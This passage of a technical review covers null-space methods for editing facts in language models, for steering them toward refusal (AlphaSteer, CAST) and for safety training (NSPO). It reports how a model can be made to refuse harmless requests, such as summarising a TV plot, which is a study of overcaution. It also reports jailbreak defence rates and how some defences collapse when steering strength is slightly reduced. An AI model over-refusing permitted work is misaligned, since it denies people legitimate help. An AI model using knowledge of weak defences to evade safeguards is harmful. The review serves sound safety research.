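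Some researchers use a stricter version of specificity, which counts a prompt only if the correct answer is the most probable of all possible answers. Unedited Llama-3-8B scores 89.48 in Fang and colleagues' tests and about 22 in those of Liu and colleagues, who use the stricter version. Both groups call their measure specificity, but their scores are not comparable.

### Damage that specificity misses

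*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) made the neighbourhood prompts harder by putting a statement of the edit before each one. In the Acolman case, the model would first get the statement that Acolman is in Poland, then the prompt about Guadalajara. This version of the benchmark, CounterFact+, can expose an edit that affects answers about other subjects whenever the edited subject appears nearby, which the plain prompts don't test. Interpreting the results fairly also requires the unedited model's score, because a mention of Poland might change that model's answers too.

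Another gap is in testing other facts about Acolman. If the town were in Poland, its currency would be the zloty, but its population would be the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test both whether related facts change when they should and whether they otherwise stay the same. It found that prominent editing methods often failed to update the facts that follow from an edit. Putting the new fact into the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that, of the benchmark's six types of test, models do worst on those that chain two facts together. On GPT-J, an older open model, Fang and colleagues' method had an efficacy of 99.75 on CounterFact but answered only 5.03% of multi-step questions correctly on another benchmark, MQuAKE.

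RippleEdits shows that a factual edit should change some other answers too, so leaving everything else unchanged is the wrong goal. Before measuring collateral damage, researchers have to decide which changes follow from the edit.

Edits also often damage facts about the edited subject that should stay the same. *FisherEdit* ran 1,000 edits on OLMo-3-7B with AlphaEdit, the null-space method of Fang and colleagues. Specificity was 72.76 on CounterFact but only 33.39 on RippleEdits, which includes other facts about the same subject. In two thirds of the RippleEdits prompts, the edited model ranked the edit's new answer above the correct one. On Mistral-7B, specificity on RippleEdits was 45.67. This probably happens because the editor takes the key from the subject's last token, so many facts about a subject such as Acolman reach the matrix through nearly the same key. *Efficiently Quantifying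 and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise traces unwanted side effects to correlations inside the model, which need not match what people consider related.

Researchers have also criticized efficacy scores. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied single edits to Llama-2-7B-chat and scored them both in the usual way and under realistic conditions.

| Method | CounterFact, usual | CounterFact, realistic | QAEdit, usual | QAEdit, realistic |
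|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.6% | 83.6% | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 99.7% | 79.7% | 92.9% | 55.2% |

QAEdit is a set of question-answering edits. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so damage accumulated from earlier edits can't explain the gap. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) mention that scores can mislead when they rely on teacher forcing, where the test supplies the correct beginning of an answer and checks only whether the model continues it. The table measures whether edits work, not their side effects. But this lenient scoring would also flatter a method that looks local partly because its edits are weak.

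### What AlphaEdit's projector removes

AlphaEdit takes its retained keys from a random sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts. The eigenvalue cut-off determines how much of the space its projector excludes.

The projector blocks very few directions. *FisherEdit* plotted the eigenvalues for a layer of Llama-3-8B and found that only a few dozen exceed the default cut-off. Keys in that model have 14,336 entries (*Context Copying Modulation*, 2025), so more than 99% of the directions remain open to editing and the projector is almost the identity matrix.

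The few dozen closed directions are the ones that the retained keys use most, so they may matter despite being few. *FisherEdit* reports that switching the projector off left all three scores nearly unchanged over most of the range of ridge weights. The projector may still help modestly. In the paper's tables, specificity after 1,000 edits at a ridge weight of 0.001 was 74.95 with the projector and 72.22 with the ridge term alone. Repeated runs of AlphaEdit with the edits shuffled varied by about 0.3 points, so the difference is probably real.

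The model stays usable through repeated edits only if the ridge term has enough weight. At a weight of $10^{-5}$, the size of each update grew by many orders of magnitude as edits accumulated. At $10^{-4}$ it spiked occasionally, and from $10^{-3}$ upwards it stayed bounded. Varying the weight between $10^{-3}$ and 1 changed the average of the three scores by less than two points on each of the three models tested.

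When Fang and colleagues cut the list of retained facts to a tenth of its length, specificity on Llama-3-8B fell from 67.88 to 56.12, while efficacy fell by less than four points. This is hard to reconcile with a projector that does almost nothing, because a shorter list should then have made little difference. Their table may contain errors, however, because several scores for the other two models are identical to two decimal places at a fifth and at a tenth of the list's length.

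### AlphaEdit on facts and on general abilities

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

| Model | Efficacy, MEMIT | Efficacy, AlphaEdit | Specificity, unedited | Specificity, MEMIT | Specificity, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.65 | 98.90 | 89.48 | 51.56 | 67.88 |
| GPT-J | 98.55 | 99.75 | 83.11 | 63.64 | 75.48 |
| GPT2-XL | 94.70 | 99.50 | 78.53 | 60.50 | 66.39 |

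AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on every model, but it still disturbed neighbouring facts considerably. On Llama-3-8B it lowered specificity by 21.6 points, more than half of the unedited model's margin over chance (50%).

Editing did less damage to facts less closely related to the edited ones. The ZsRE benchmark tests specificity with unrelated trivia, such as a question about the significance of the Sahara desert. Llama-3-8B scored 31.89 on these questions before a separate run of 2,000 ZsRE edits and 32.55 after it, so a test that used only unrelated questions would have shown no damage.

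The sample texts illustrate the scores. One edit changed the location of Lower Assam from India to Romania in GPT2-XL. After editing with RECT, a rival method, the model produced long runs of "Romania to Romania". With AlphaEdit, it wrote fluent travel advice but named Bari, an Italian city, as the capital of Romania.

Fang and colleagues measured general abilities with six standard language tests, including sentiment, grammar and the broad knowledge test MMLU. AlphaEdit kept Llama-3-8B at its original level through 3,000 edits, while the scores of the older methods approached zero after 2,000. Other groups found more damage. *EvoEdit* reported that 2,000 edits made one at a time with AlphaEdit lowered the same model's scores on sentiment and paraphrase detection. *FisherEdit* found that 1,000 edits noticeably reduced performance in writing code and answering graduate-level science questions,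 neither of which was among the six tests.

*FisherEdit* also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Of these measures, perplexity is the closest to a language model's unconditional prior. It rose from 10.826 after 200 edits to 11.110 after 1,000 under *FisherEdit*'s own method, and rose more under AlphaEdit.

### Leakage and BetaEdit's repair

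Over Liu and colleagues' 2,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily and often exceeded MEMIT's. Every AlphaEdit edit leaks a little because the retained keys leave no exact null space. AlphaEdit also drops the penalty MEMIT places on leakage, because an exact projector would have made it redundant.

Liu and colleagues' method, BetaEdit, puts the penalty back and adds the keys of all earlier edits to the inputs it protects. At step $t$ it forms

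$$C_t=\lambda_1K_0K_0^\top+\sum_{i<t}K_iK_i^\top$$

and applies the edit

$$\Delta_t=R_tK_t^\top P_t\big(\lambda_2 I+(K_tK_t^\top+C_t)P_t\big)^{-1}.$$

Here $R_t$ is the change that the new facts require, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the weights of the penalty and the ridge term. The projector $P_t$ is now computed from $C_t$, so it excludes directions that earlier edits have used. Recomputing it takes a lot of compute, so BetaEdit does this only about once every 1,000 edits.

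Liu and colleagues explain why this protects the rest of the model as well as earlier edits by looking at the size of the accumulated change. When new edits overlap with old ones, their changes add up in the same directions. Ten changes of length 1 in one direction add up to a length of 10, but ten at right angles to each other add up to only $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$. Protecting old keys pushes new edits towards right angles, so the total change is smaller and affects the rest of the model less. The proof assumes that edits never partly cancel each other out. The team also tried shrinking every edit, and protecting random keys instead of the real ones. Both slowed the growth somewhat but made the edits less successful.

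The results below are for Llama-3-8B on CounterFact, with one edit at a time and the strict scoring rule. All three methods protect earlier edits in some form.

| Method | Efficacy, 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 | Specificity, 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 21.8 |
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 | 21.5 | 14.4 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 | 19.4 | 0 | 0 |
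| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 19.0 | 15.1 | 10.2 |

A score of zero means the model has collapsed and no longer gives usable answers to anything. BetaEdit was the only method to avoid this at 10,000 edits, but it lost more than half of its specificity. Its MMLU score was 57.4, about three points below the 60.1 that Liu and colleagues report for Llama-3-8B after 300 edits with earlier edits protected. A model's score on a broad benchmark can therefore look almost normal even when the model has lost much of its accuracy on facts close to the edits.

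Collapse also depends on the model. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit still had an efficacy of 82.6 after 10,000 edits, compared with 86.0 for BetaEdit. MMLU is of little use for detecting collapse in GPT-J, because the model scores about 25, roughly what guessing would give.

Both parts of the repair were necessary on Llama-3-8B. Without the penalty, or with a projector that ignored earlier edits, the model collapsed within 5,000 CounterFact edits. The collapse with the outdated projector is odd, because MEMIT has the penalty but no projector and still reached 87.1. An outdated projector may be worse than none, or the penalty weights may explain the difference.

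Liu and colleagues' results for MEMIT also make it unclear what explains AlphaEdit's original lead. Fang and colleagues report an efficacy of 65.65 for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits, under the lenient rule. MEMIT did much better in Liu and colleagues' tests, which used the strict rule and more than twice as many edits. Perhaps Fang and colleagues' runs of MEMIT didn't protect previous edits, although the formula they give for it does. In that case, much of AlphaEdit's advantage would come from protecting its own previous edits. When Liu and colleagues gave MEMIT and two similar methods BetaEdit's updated projector, all three still worked after 10,000 edits.

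### EvoEdit's moving projector

*EvoEdit* had already proposed updating the projector, and it does so after every batch. It takes the keys $K$ of the latest edits, projects them with the current $P$, and finds the main directions of the result. With these directions as the columns of $Q$, the next projector is

$$P_{\text{new}}=P-QQ^\top .$$

This avoids decomposing the whole covariance again. In timing tests of 500 edits, EvoEdit was about 1.6 to 3.5 times as fast as AlphaEdit.

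After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in the main comparison, EvoEdit and AlphaEdit had similar specificity, at 69.99 and 67.88. The gap was wider after 10,000 edits in batches of 100, scored under the lenient rule. EvoEdit then had an efficacy of 98.29 and a specificity of 63.91, compared with 66.78 and 51.79 for AlphaEdit. MEMIT had 49.73 and 51.54, about what random guessing would score.

The moving projector mainly preserves the edits themselves. In a run of 2,000 single edits, accuracy on the first 100 edited facts fell by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit. EvoEdit also did better than AlphaEdit on the four general tests in that run, though both methods' scores declined.

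*EvoEdit* proves that its projector excludes all earlier keys exactly, provided that no components are cut off. The proof doesn't restore the original guarantee, because the first projector still depends on a cut-off for the Wikipedia keys. Unlike BetaEdit, EvoEdit doesn't penalise the resulting leakage. Each edited layer also has only 14,336 directions, so 10,000 edits would use up 10,000 of them if every edited fact took a new one. A cut-off slows this down by ignoring small components, but it allows some interference.

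Testing BetaEdit and EvoEdit under the same conditions would be useful, because their published results use different batch sizes and scoring rules. *EvoEdit*'s main table also lists identical MEMIT scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the paper's comparison with MEMIT on Qwen is unreliable.

### One edit or thousands

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) distinguishes slow decline from sudden failure. The study applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-J repeatedly, editing one fact at a time. With both methods, specificity fell steadily before the model broke down. With ROME, a single "disabling" edit could cause the breakdown. MEMIT was more robust to such edits, and the model's decline stayed gradual for much longer.

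Most single edits have effects too small to detect with a general benchmark. After 300 edits to Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues measured an MMLU score of 57.0 without protection for earlier edits and 60.1 with it, an average difference of about a hundredth of a point per edit. By 2,000 edits, the unprotected model's score had collapsed to 10.0, while the protected model scored 59.8. An unchanged score after one edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit was local, and a collapse after thousands of edits doesn't prove that each one did noticeable harm.

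Ren and colleagues argue that even one edit can disturb a model more than its size suggests. They break a layer's output into directions and compare the change along each with how much the output normally varies there:

$$R_i=\frac{\sqrt n\,|c_i|}{\sigma_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the change along direction $i$, and $\sigma_i/\sqrt n$ is the typical variation over $n$ inputs. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, $\sigma_i$ ranges from 302.6 down to less than 0.00001, so a tiny change can be enormous by this measure. A single edit often pushed $R_i$ above 1 in many directions. AlphaEdit's projector offers no protection against this, since it restricts which inputs trigger a change and not which directions of the output change.

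$R_i$ can be large without any damage to the model. Ren and colleagues say they don't assume the quiet directions carry meaning, and if later layers ignore them, changing them has no visible effect. Their experiments are stronger evidence. Methods that edit weights consistently harmed core abilities, and a simple system that looks up the new facts and adds them to the prompt did better in every condition.

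### From facts to safety edits

Fang and colleagues name safety as a possible future use of AlphaEdit but didn't test it. *CounterMoral* (2026) comes closer to a direct test by applying editing methods, including ROME, to moral judgements in GPT2-XL, with a smaller ROME experiment on Llama-2-7B. A moral judgement has no subject like "Acolman Municipality", so the editor takes the key from the last token of the phrase that describes the action. Each edit changes the verdict on only one described action, which still falls short of removing toxic language or stopping a model from helping with dangerous requests.

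The choice of token could be a serious obstacle to safety editing. Factual editing works as well as it does partly because each fact in the benchmarks has its own subject, and so its own key. Liu and colleagues tried taking the key from the last token of the whole prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". On Llama-3-8B, efficacy was only 54.7% after 300 edits, even with earlier edits protected, and the model had collapsed by 2,000 edits. Harmful requests can be worded in many ways and rarely share one subject, so safety edits may have to use keys that harmless prompts share.

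Safety edits also need a higher standard of success. On Qwen2.5-7B, *FisherEdit* measured a generality of about 64% for AlphaEdit after 1,000 edits. The old answer was therefore still more likely than the new one for roughly a third of the rephrased prompts, even though nobody had chosen those prompts to defeat the edit. That may be tolerable for a town's location, but it would be a failure for instructions on making a weapon.

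Collapse after 10,000 edits may matter less, because a developer might need only a few safety edits. Safety edits are more likely to share the pattern of damage seen with factual edits, which did the most harm to other facts about the same subject and to neighbouring facts, and the least to distant trivia. If so, an edit meant to stop a model from helping with poisons would mostly affect its answers to legitimate toxicology questions, and scores on a general benchmark such as MMLU would hardly change.

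## Null-space constraints on refusal and safety training in language models

Harmful requests cover many subjects, but developers train chat models to refuse all of them. Refusing produces a recognisable pattern in a model's activations, which researchers can use to make the model refuse more often. It is harder to do this without changing how the model answers harmless requests.

### The refusal direction

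Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single vector controls much of a chat model's refusal behaviour. To find this refusal direction, researchers run two sets of prompts through the model, one that it refuses and one that it answers, and record the activation $h$ at the last token of each prompt in a chosen layer. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r=\bar h_{\text{refused}}-\bar h_{\text{answered}} .$$

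Adding a multiple of this vector while the model runs, $h'=h+\lambda r$, makes a refusal more likely. The weights stay as they were.

Adding $r$ to every input causes needless refusals. By definition, at $\lambda=1$ this moves the average answered prompt exactly onto the average refused prompt. The added vector is the same whatever the user asks, so a question about a cartoon moves as far as a question about a bomb. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B in *AlphaSteer*, and the model then refused to summarise the plot of *Breaking Bad*. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process?", the unedited model answered 92.4% of the prompts and the steered model answered 4%.

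*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusal directions raised refusals most in Llama models, less in Qwen and least in Gemma. The size of the effect may also depend on which tokens are steered. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which adds the vector at every token. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) instead pushes only the first token of the reply towards refusal, and suggests this as a less intrusive alternative.

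Researchers also disagree about whether refusal has a single direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) contrasts the result of Arditi and colleagues with later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found several independent directions that each affect refusal. One effective direction is enough for a method that only has to cause refusals, so the dispute matters more for the claim that safety occupies its own region.

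### AlphaSteer's learned gate

Sheng and colleagues' method, AlphaSteer, replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the input:

$$h'=h+\lambda\,\Delta h .$$

The matrix $\Delta$ has to meet two demands. Let the columns of $H_b$ be the activations of benign prompts and the columns of $H_m$ those of harmful ones, and let every column of $R$ be the refusal direction $r$. Then the method needs $\Delta H_b=0$ and $\Delta H_m=R$. These are the same demands as for a null-space weight edit, and Sheng and colleagues solve them in the same way as AlphaEdit. They build a projector $P$ from the covariance of the benign activations and fit the rest by least squares with a ridge term of weight $\alpha$:

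$$\Delta=RH_m^\top P\,\big(PH_mH_m^\top P+\alpha P\big)^{+}P .$$

The plus sign stands for the pseudoinverse, which extends the idea of an inverse to matrices that have none.

Because all the columns of $R$ are identical, the formula simplifies. With $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones, $R=r\mathbf 1^\top$, and therefore

$$\Delta h=(w^\top h)\,r,\qquad w=P\,\big(PH_mH_m^\top P+\alpha P\big)^{+}PH_m\mathbf 1 .$$

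AlphaSteer always pushes along the refusal direction and learns only a score, $w^\top h$, that sets how hard to push. The score should be close to 0 for benign prompts and close to 1 for harmful ones, but it isn't confined to that range. An unfamiliar input could receive a large score, or a negative one that makes refusal less likely.

CAST (Conditional Activation Steering), an earlier method by Lee and colleagues, uses a hard threshold, whereas AlphaSteer uses a sliding score. CAST compares the activation with a reference vector and adds the full refusal direction if the similarity falls on the harmful side of the threshold, and nothing otherwise.

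### Results against jailbreaks

Sheng and colleagues fitted AlphaSteer on about 14,000 benign prompts and 2,000 harmful ones, then tested it on seven kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data. Jailbreaks are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, for example through role-play, coded text or automatically optimised wording. Defence success is the share of jailbreak prompts the model refuses. Utility is the average of four scores: the share of XSTest prompts answered, the win rate on general instructions (AlpacaEval), and accuracy on two mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

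| Method | Defence success | Utility | XSTest answered | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.00% | 67.1 | 92.4% | 45% | 81% |
| Uniform steering | 100.00% | 29.1 | 4.0% | 37% | 65% |
| CAST | 80.57% | 30.2 | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal training | 68.57% | 56.9 | 90.0% | 27% | 79% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.93% | 67.3 | 91.2% | 46% | 84% |

AlphaSteer protected the model less than uniform steering did, but it kept the model's utility. Recalculating the defence averages from their seven scores gives 49.4% for the unedited model and 92.7% for AlphaSteer, which barely changes the gain. Each mathematics test had only 100 questions, so the three-point rise on GSM8K could easily be due to chance. On Qwen2.5-7B, defence success rose from 20.57% to 97.29% while utility fell from 77.6 to 75.9. On Gemma-2-9b, defence success rose from 24.69% to 98.20% while utility fell from 63.8 to 62.4.

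Uniform steering cut Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K from 96% to 1%, even though the model still answered 71.6% of the XSTest prompts. The refusal direction evidently disturbs computations other than refusal, so a method that uses it depends on the gate staying closed for ordinary inputs.

CAST scored zero on both mathematics tests with all three models. On Llama, Sheng and colleagues traced this to the problems' similarity scores, most of which fell on the harmful side of CAST's threshold. A threshold tuned on mathematics might have avoided the failure. The XSTest score of 90% did not reveal it, so a test for needless refusals on dangerous-looking prompts can miss needless refusals elsewhere.

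AlphaSteer's benign sample included 900 mathematics problems, which could have given it an unfair advantage. To check, Sheng and colleagues removed these problems. Llama then scored 48% on MATH and 84% on GSM8K, so the protection extended to a subject missing from the sample. Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 95% to 91%.

The defence figures depend on the judge. The main results use GPT-4o, which counts only an explicit refusal as a success. When Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the same replies, the unedited Llama model's defence success was 71.00% and AlphaSteer's was 99.29%. Most of the difference between the judges on the unedited model came from coded prompts, where it scored 0% with GPT-4o and 100% with Llama Guard. The model often replied to these prompts with harmless nonsense instead of refusing.

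AlphaSteer's defence against some attacks also weakens sharply when the steering strength is slightly reduced. Defence success against an attack that scrambles the text of a request was 84% at the default strength of 0.5, 18% at 0.45 and 0% at 0.4. When an attacker could optimise prompts with full access to the steered model, AlphaSteer's defence success was 95.5%, compared with 79.5% for uniform steering.

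### How well the benign sample covers new prompts

The benign activations leave no exact null space, so Sheng and colleagues treat the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues as empty. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, this protects 1,638 directions. They then measured how much of a new benign activation lies in the protected directions:

$$c(h)=\frac{\|(I-P)h\|^2}{\|h\|^2}.$$

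The layer averages ranged from 0.959 to 0.993. Because $c$ is a share of squared length, a value of 0.959 still leaves about a fifth of the activation's length in the open directions, where the gate can respond to it. Benign prompts are therefore left unsteered only if $w$ gives this remainder a low score.

Varying the share of open directions on Llama shows what the projector contributes.

| Directions left open | Defence success | Utility |
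|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.80% | 67.40 |
| 30% | 92.37% | 67.30 |
| 60% | 91.93% | 67.30 |
| 90% | 97.91% | 63.42 |
| 99% | 98.80% | 42.07 |

In knowledge editing, AlphaEdit's projector left more than 99% of directions open and added little to the ridge term. Here, a projector that loose lowers utility by 25 points, so the null-space constraint has a substantial effect. Sheng and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they shrank the benign sample. With 3,000 prompts instead of 14,000, utility fell to 52.85. With 1,000 prompts, defence success rose to 99.71%, because the gate opened for more inputs of every kind.

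*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a rival method with one gate per token and reports that it balances safety and MMLU accuracy better than AlphaSteer on three models, with the widest gap on Qwen2.5-7B. The rival method's developers ran this comparison themselves and fitted AlphaSteer to average activations instead of last-token ones, although they say this change helped AlphaSteer.

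Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested the effects of steering on requests close to the target. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given a harmful answer. For each case they generated 19 variants of the harmful request and ten benign neighbours, five with the same structure as the request and five that reuse its dangerous words in a harmless context. They applied AlphaSteer, CAST, uniform steering and AdaSteer to four of the models. When steering strongly suppressed harmful answers to the variants, the model could also refuse many of the benign neighbours, even if its MMLU score hardly changed. Factual edits follow the same pattern, with damage concentrated near the target and barely visible on a broad benchmark.

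### Projecting the gradients of safety training

AlphaSteer leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the null-space idea to training. The "alignment tax" is the loss of general ability that often follows safety training, when training on harmful requests also affects unrelated tasks.

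Their method, NSPO, builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each prompt, a safety classifier scores them, and training raises the probability of replies that score above the group's average. Each training step produces a gradient $G$ for every weight matrix $W$. NSPO first records the inputs $K$ that each matrix receives on a sample of general tasks, builds the null-space projector $P$ from them, and replaces $G$ with $GP$, so that no step changes the matrix's output for those inputs. As in Wang and colleagues' work on continual learning, the projected gradient can't point against the original one, though it may shrink to zero.

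The guarantee that updates won't affect the sampled inputs assumes plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which are standard for language models, rescale each entry of the gradient separately, which can move a projected gradient out of the null space. With these optimisers, the guarantee holds only if the projection comes after the rescaling. Even then, updates are likely to have some effect on the sampled inputs because NSPO uses an eigenvalue cut-off ($5\times10^{-4}$).

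Niu and colleagues trained two models on 11,000 safety prompts. They built the projector from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure the share of harmful requests the model complies with, so lower scores on these two are better.

| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.50% | 0.18% | 13.83% | 0.50% |
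| SORRY-Bench | 34.15% | 16.81% | 41.88% | 19.54% |
| MMLU | 63.79% | 63.64% | 71.71% | 71.74% |
| AlpacaEval | 96.15% | 93.23% | 94.35% | 94.33% |
| GSM8K | 75.44% | 76.42% | 81.65% | 81.96% |

The only sizeable loss in the table is on AlpacaEval for Llama. Some competing methods were safer on SORRY-Bench, where lower scores are better, but did far more damage to general capability. Preference training on safety labels cut Llama's SORRY-Bench score to 14.83%, but its GSM8K score fell to 62.55%. W-DOOR cut Qwen's SORRY-Bench score to 15.00% and left its GSM8K score at 57.85%. BFPO, which trains on helpfulness and safety together, raised Llama's GSM8K score to 78.32% but left its SORRY-Bench score at 29.73%.

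None of the seven general benchmarks that Niu and colleagues used tests for needless refusals. A model could therefore get the same scores as those in the table even if it had started to refuse legitimate questions about poisons or computer security. The projector wouldn't prevent these refusals, because the sample used to build it contains no such questions.

### The comparison with a KL penalty

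GRPO normally includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its old predictions. NSPO drops the penalty because keeping an unsafe model close to its old predictions works against the purpose of the training. Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with training under the KL penalty and training without any constraint. Unconstrained training made the models safe but clearly weakened their general abilities. The KL penalty prevented most of that loss but severely weakened the safety gains. NSPO preserved most of the models' general abilities and most of the safety gains.

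They present this comparison only in charts and for a single penalty weight, which they report as 0.1 in the main text but 0.001 in a table of settings. A fair test would try several weights.

A more basic problem is that GRPO computes the penalty on replies to the training prompts, which here are safety prompts. It therefore penalises change where the training is supposed to cause it, and doesn't measure change on ordinary text. The natural comparison for a projector built from general tasks would be a KL penalty on general text, which would stand in for the model's prior, but the experiment doesn't include one.

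Niu and colleagues also compared how far each method moved the models' internal states. On safety prompts, NSPO moved them further than GRPO did, with or without the KL penalty. On general prompts, NSPO moved them about as far as GRPO with the penalty, and less than GRPO without it. A selective edit should produce this pattern, but the evidence comes from t-SNE plots, which reduce many dimensions to two and don't preserve distances reliably.

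The ablations show that, as with the weight edits, protecting more general behaviour leaves less room for safety changes. Increasing the general sample from 500 to 2,000 examples raised utility but reduced safety, as did lowering the eigenvalue cut-off. A mixture of mathematics, code and common-sense questions protected general ability better than any one of them alone.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a method similar to NSPO. It computes gradients on a small set of general data, then removes from each safety gradient any component along the main directions of those general gradients. This protects performance on the general data to a first approximation, while leaving the layers' outputs free to change. The paper reports a better balance between safety and general performance than standard training, but cautions that interference between gradients is only one cause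 of the alignment tax. Poor data and badly calibrated refusals can also contribute, and projection would not fix either.

### Evidence that safety has no region of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that seems to rule out such methods. They searched five Llama and Qwen models, each with between one and seven billion weights, for a set of directions that carries only safety, and didn't find one.

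They started from the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment training, which teaches it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The main directions of this difference are the obvious candidate for a safety subspace. Let $P_k$ be the projector onto the top $k$ directions. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and called the resulting weight change $\Delta$.

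In the parallel test, they kept only the part of the change inside the candidate subspace, $P_k\Delta$. A subspace specific to safety should hold more of the change from harmful training than of the change from mathematical training. This one held equal shares of both, and no more than random subspaces of the same size did. The part inside the alignment directions affected behaviour more than a random part of equal size after both kinds of training.

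The table uses their published scores to show the share of fine-tuning's full effect that remained when the projection kept half of the directions. The random directions come from a random matrix. Harm is GPT-4o-mini's rating, from 1 to 5, of the replies to harmful requests.

| Model | Maths gain, alignment directions | Maths gain, random directions | Harm increase, alignment directions | Harm increase, random directions |
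|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

Ponkshe and colleagues are right that the alignment directions amplify both kinds of training, but they describe the effect as equal. In four of the five models, the advantage over random directions is larger for harm than for mathematics. In Llama-2 7B, it is 27 percentage points for harm and 10 for mathematics. The mathematics shares are rough because the underlying accuracies have only two decimal places, and for Qwen-2.5 7B a change of 0.01 in accuracy shifts the share by 14 points. These results are at most weak evidence that the alignment directions are more closely tied to safety, and they are far from showing that a region is devoted to it.

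The orthogonal test ran the other way. The researchers fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the change inside the candidate subspace. If harm lived there, the deletion should have removed it and left the mathematics. Instead, harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together as the deleted subspace grew. Compared with random deletions, deleting the alignment directions cost more accuracy and reduced harm at about the same rate. (The accompanying table carries the label of the parallel test, so the charts are the safer guide.)

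Two checks rule out simpler explanations. MMLU scores stayed between 61% and 65% in the two models tested, so the projections did not damage the models' general abilities. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts stayed at 3–6%, so a drop in harmfulness did not come from the models refusing everything. The results also held when the team projected single layers or used a different safety training method.

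Another experiment asked whether any other region might qualify. It compared the main directions of pairs of weight changes with a measure called mode subspace overlap,

$$\text{MSO}=\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

where the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the main directions of the two changes and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are their numbers. It is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite directions, so a shared safety region should make them overlap strongly. Their overlap was never the largest. In the aligned models, the largest was between harmful and mathematical fine-tuning.

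The last experiment applied the same measure to activations. Activations from harmful and mathematical prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematical ones.

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) reaches a similar view. It tests whether the "safety regions" found with different datasets converge on the same weights, and concludes that safety probably has no consistently identifiable region. It also suggests, plausibly, that safety is entangled with general ability because a model needs that ability to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful.

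### Whether the results conflict

Ponkshe and colleagues say that their claims are compatible with the success of activation steering. They dispute a stronger assumption, that a stable, low-dimensional subspace encodes safety alone and that engineers can edit it in isolation. AlphaSteer and NSPO don't need this assumption. Their null space consists of directions that the sampled benign inputs hardly use, and it may contain traces of many things besides safety.

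A small example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose benign activations have the form $(\pm5,\pm3,0)$ and harmful ones the form $(\pm5,\pm3,1)$, with every combination of signs equally common. The main directions of both groups are the first two coordinates, so their overlap is 1, the maximum. Yet the score $w=(0,0,1)$ gives exactly 0 for every benign activation and 1 for every harmful one. The overlap measure compares the directions in which activations vary most, while AlphaSteer's gate uses those in which benign activations vary least.

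AlphaSteer's results include evidence for entanglement. When Sheng and colleagues added the refusal direction to every input, mathematics performance fell sharply, as expected if that direction also affects general abilities. AlphaSteer leaves this entanglement in place and avoids its consequences by choosing when to use the direction.

The weight experiments also restrict different sides of the matrix. NSPO multiplies the weight change by a projector on the right, which limits the inputs that trigger the change. Ponkshe and colleagues multiply on the left, which, with matrices stored in the usual way, limits the outputs the change can produce. Safety and mathematics could share a subspace of outputs even if different inputs activate it. NSPO shows that training can improve safety through input directions that general tasks rarely use, but this is little evidence of where the model's existing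 safety behaviour is stored.

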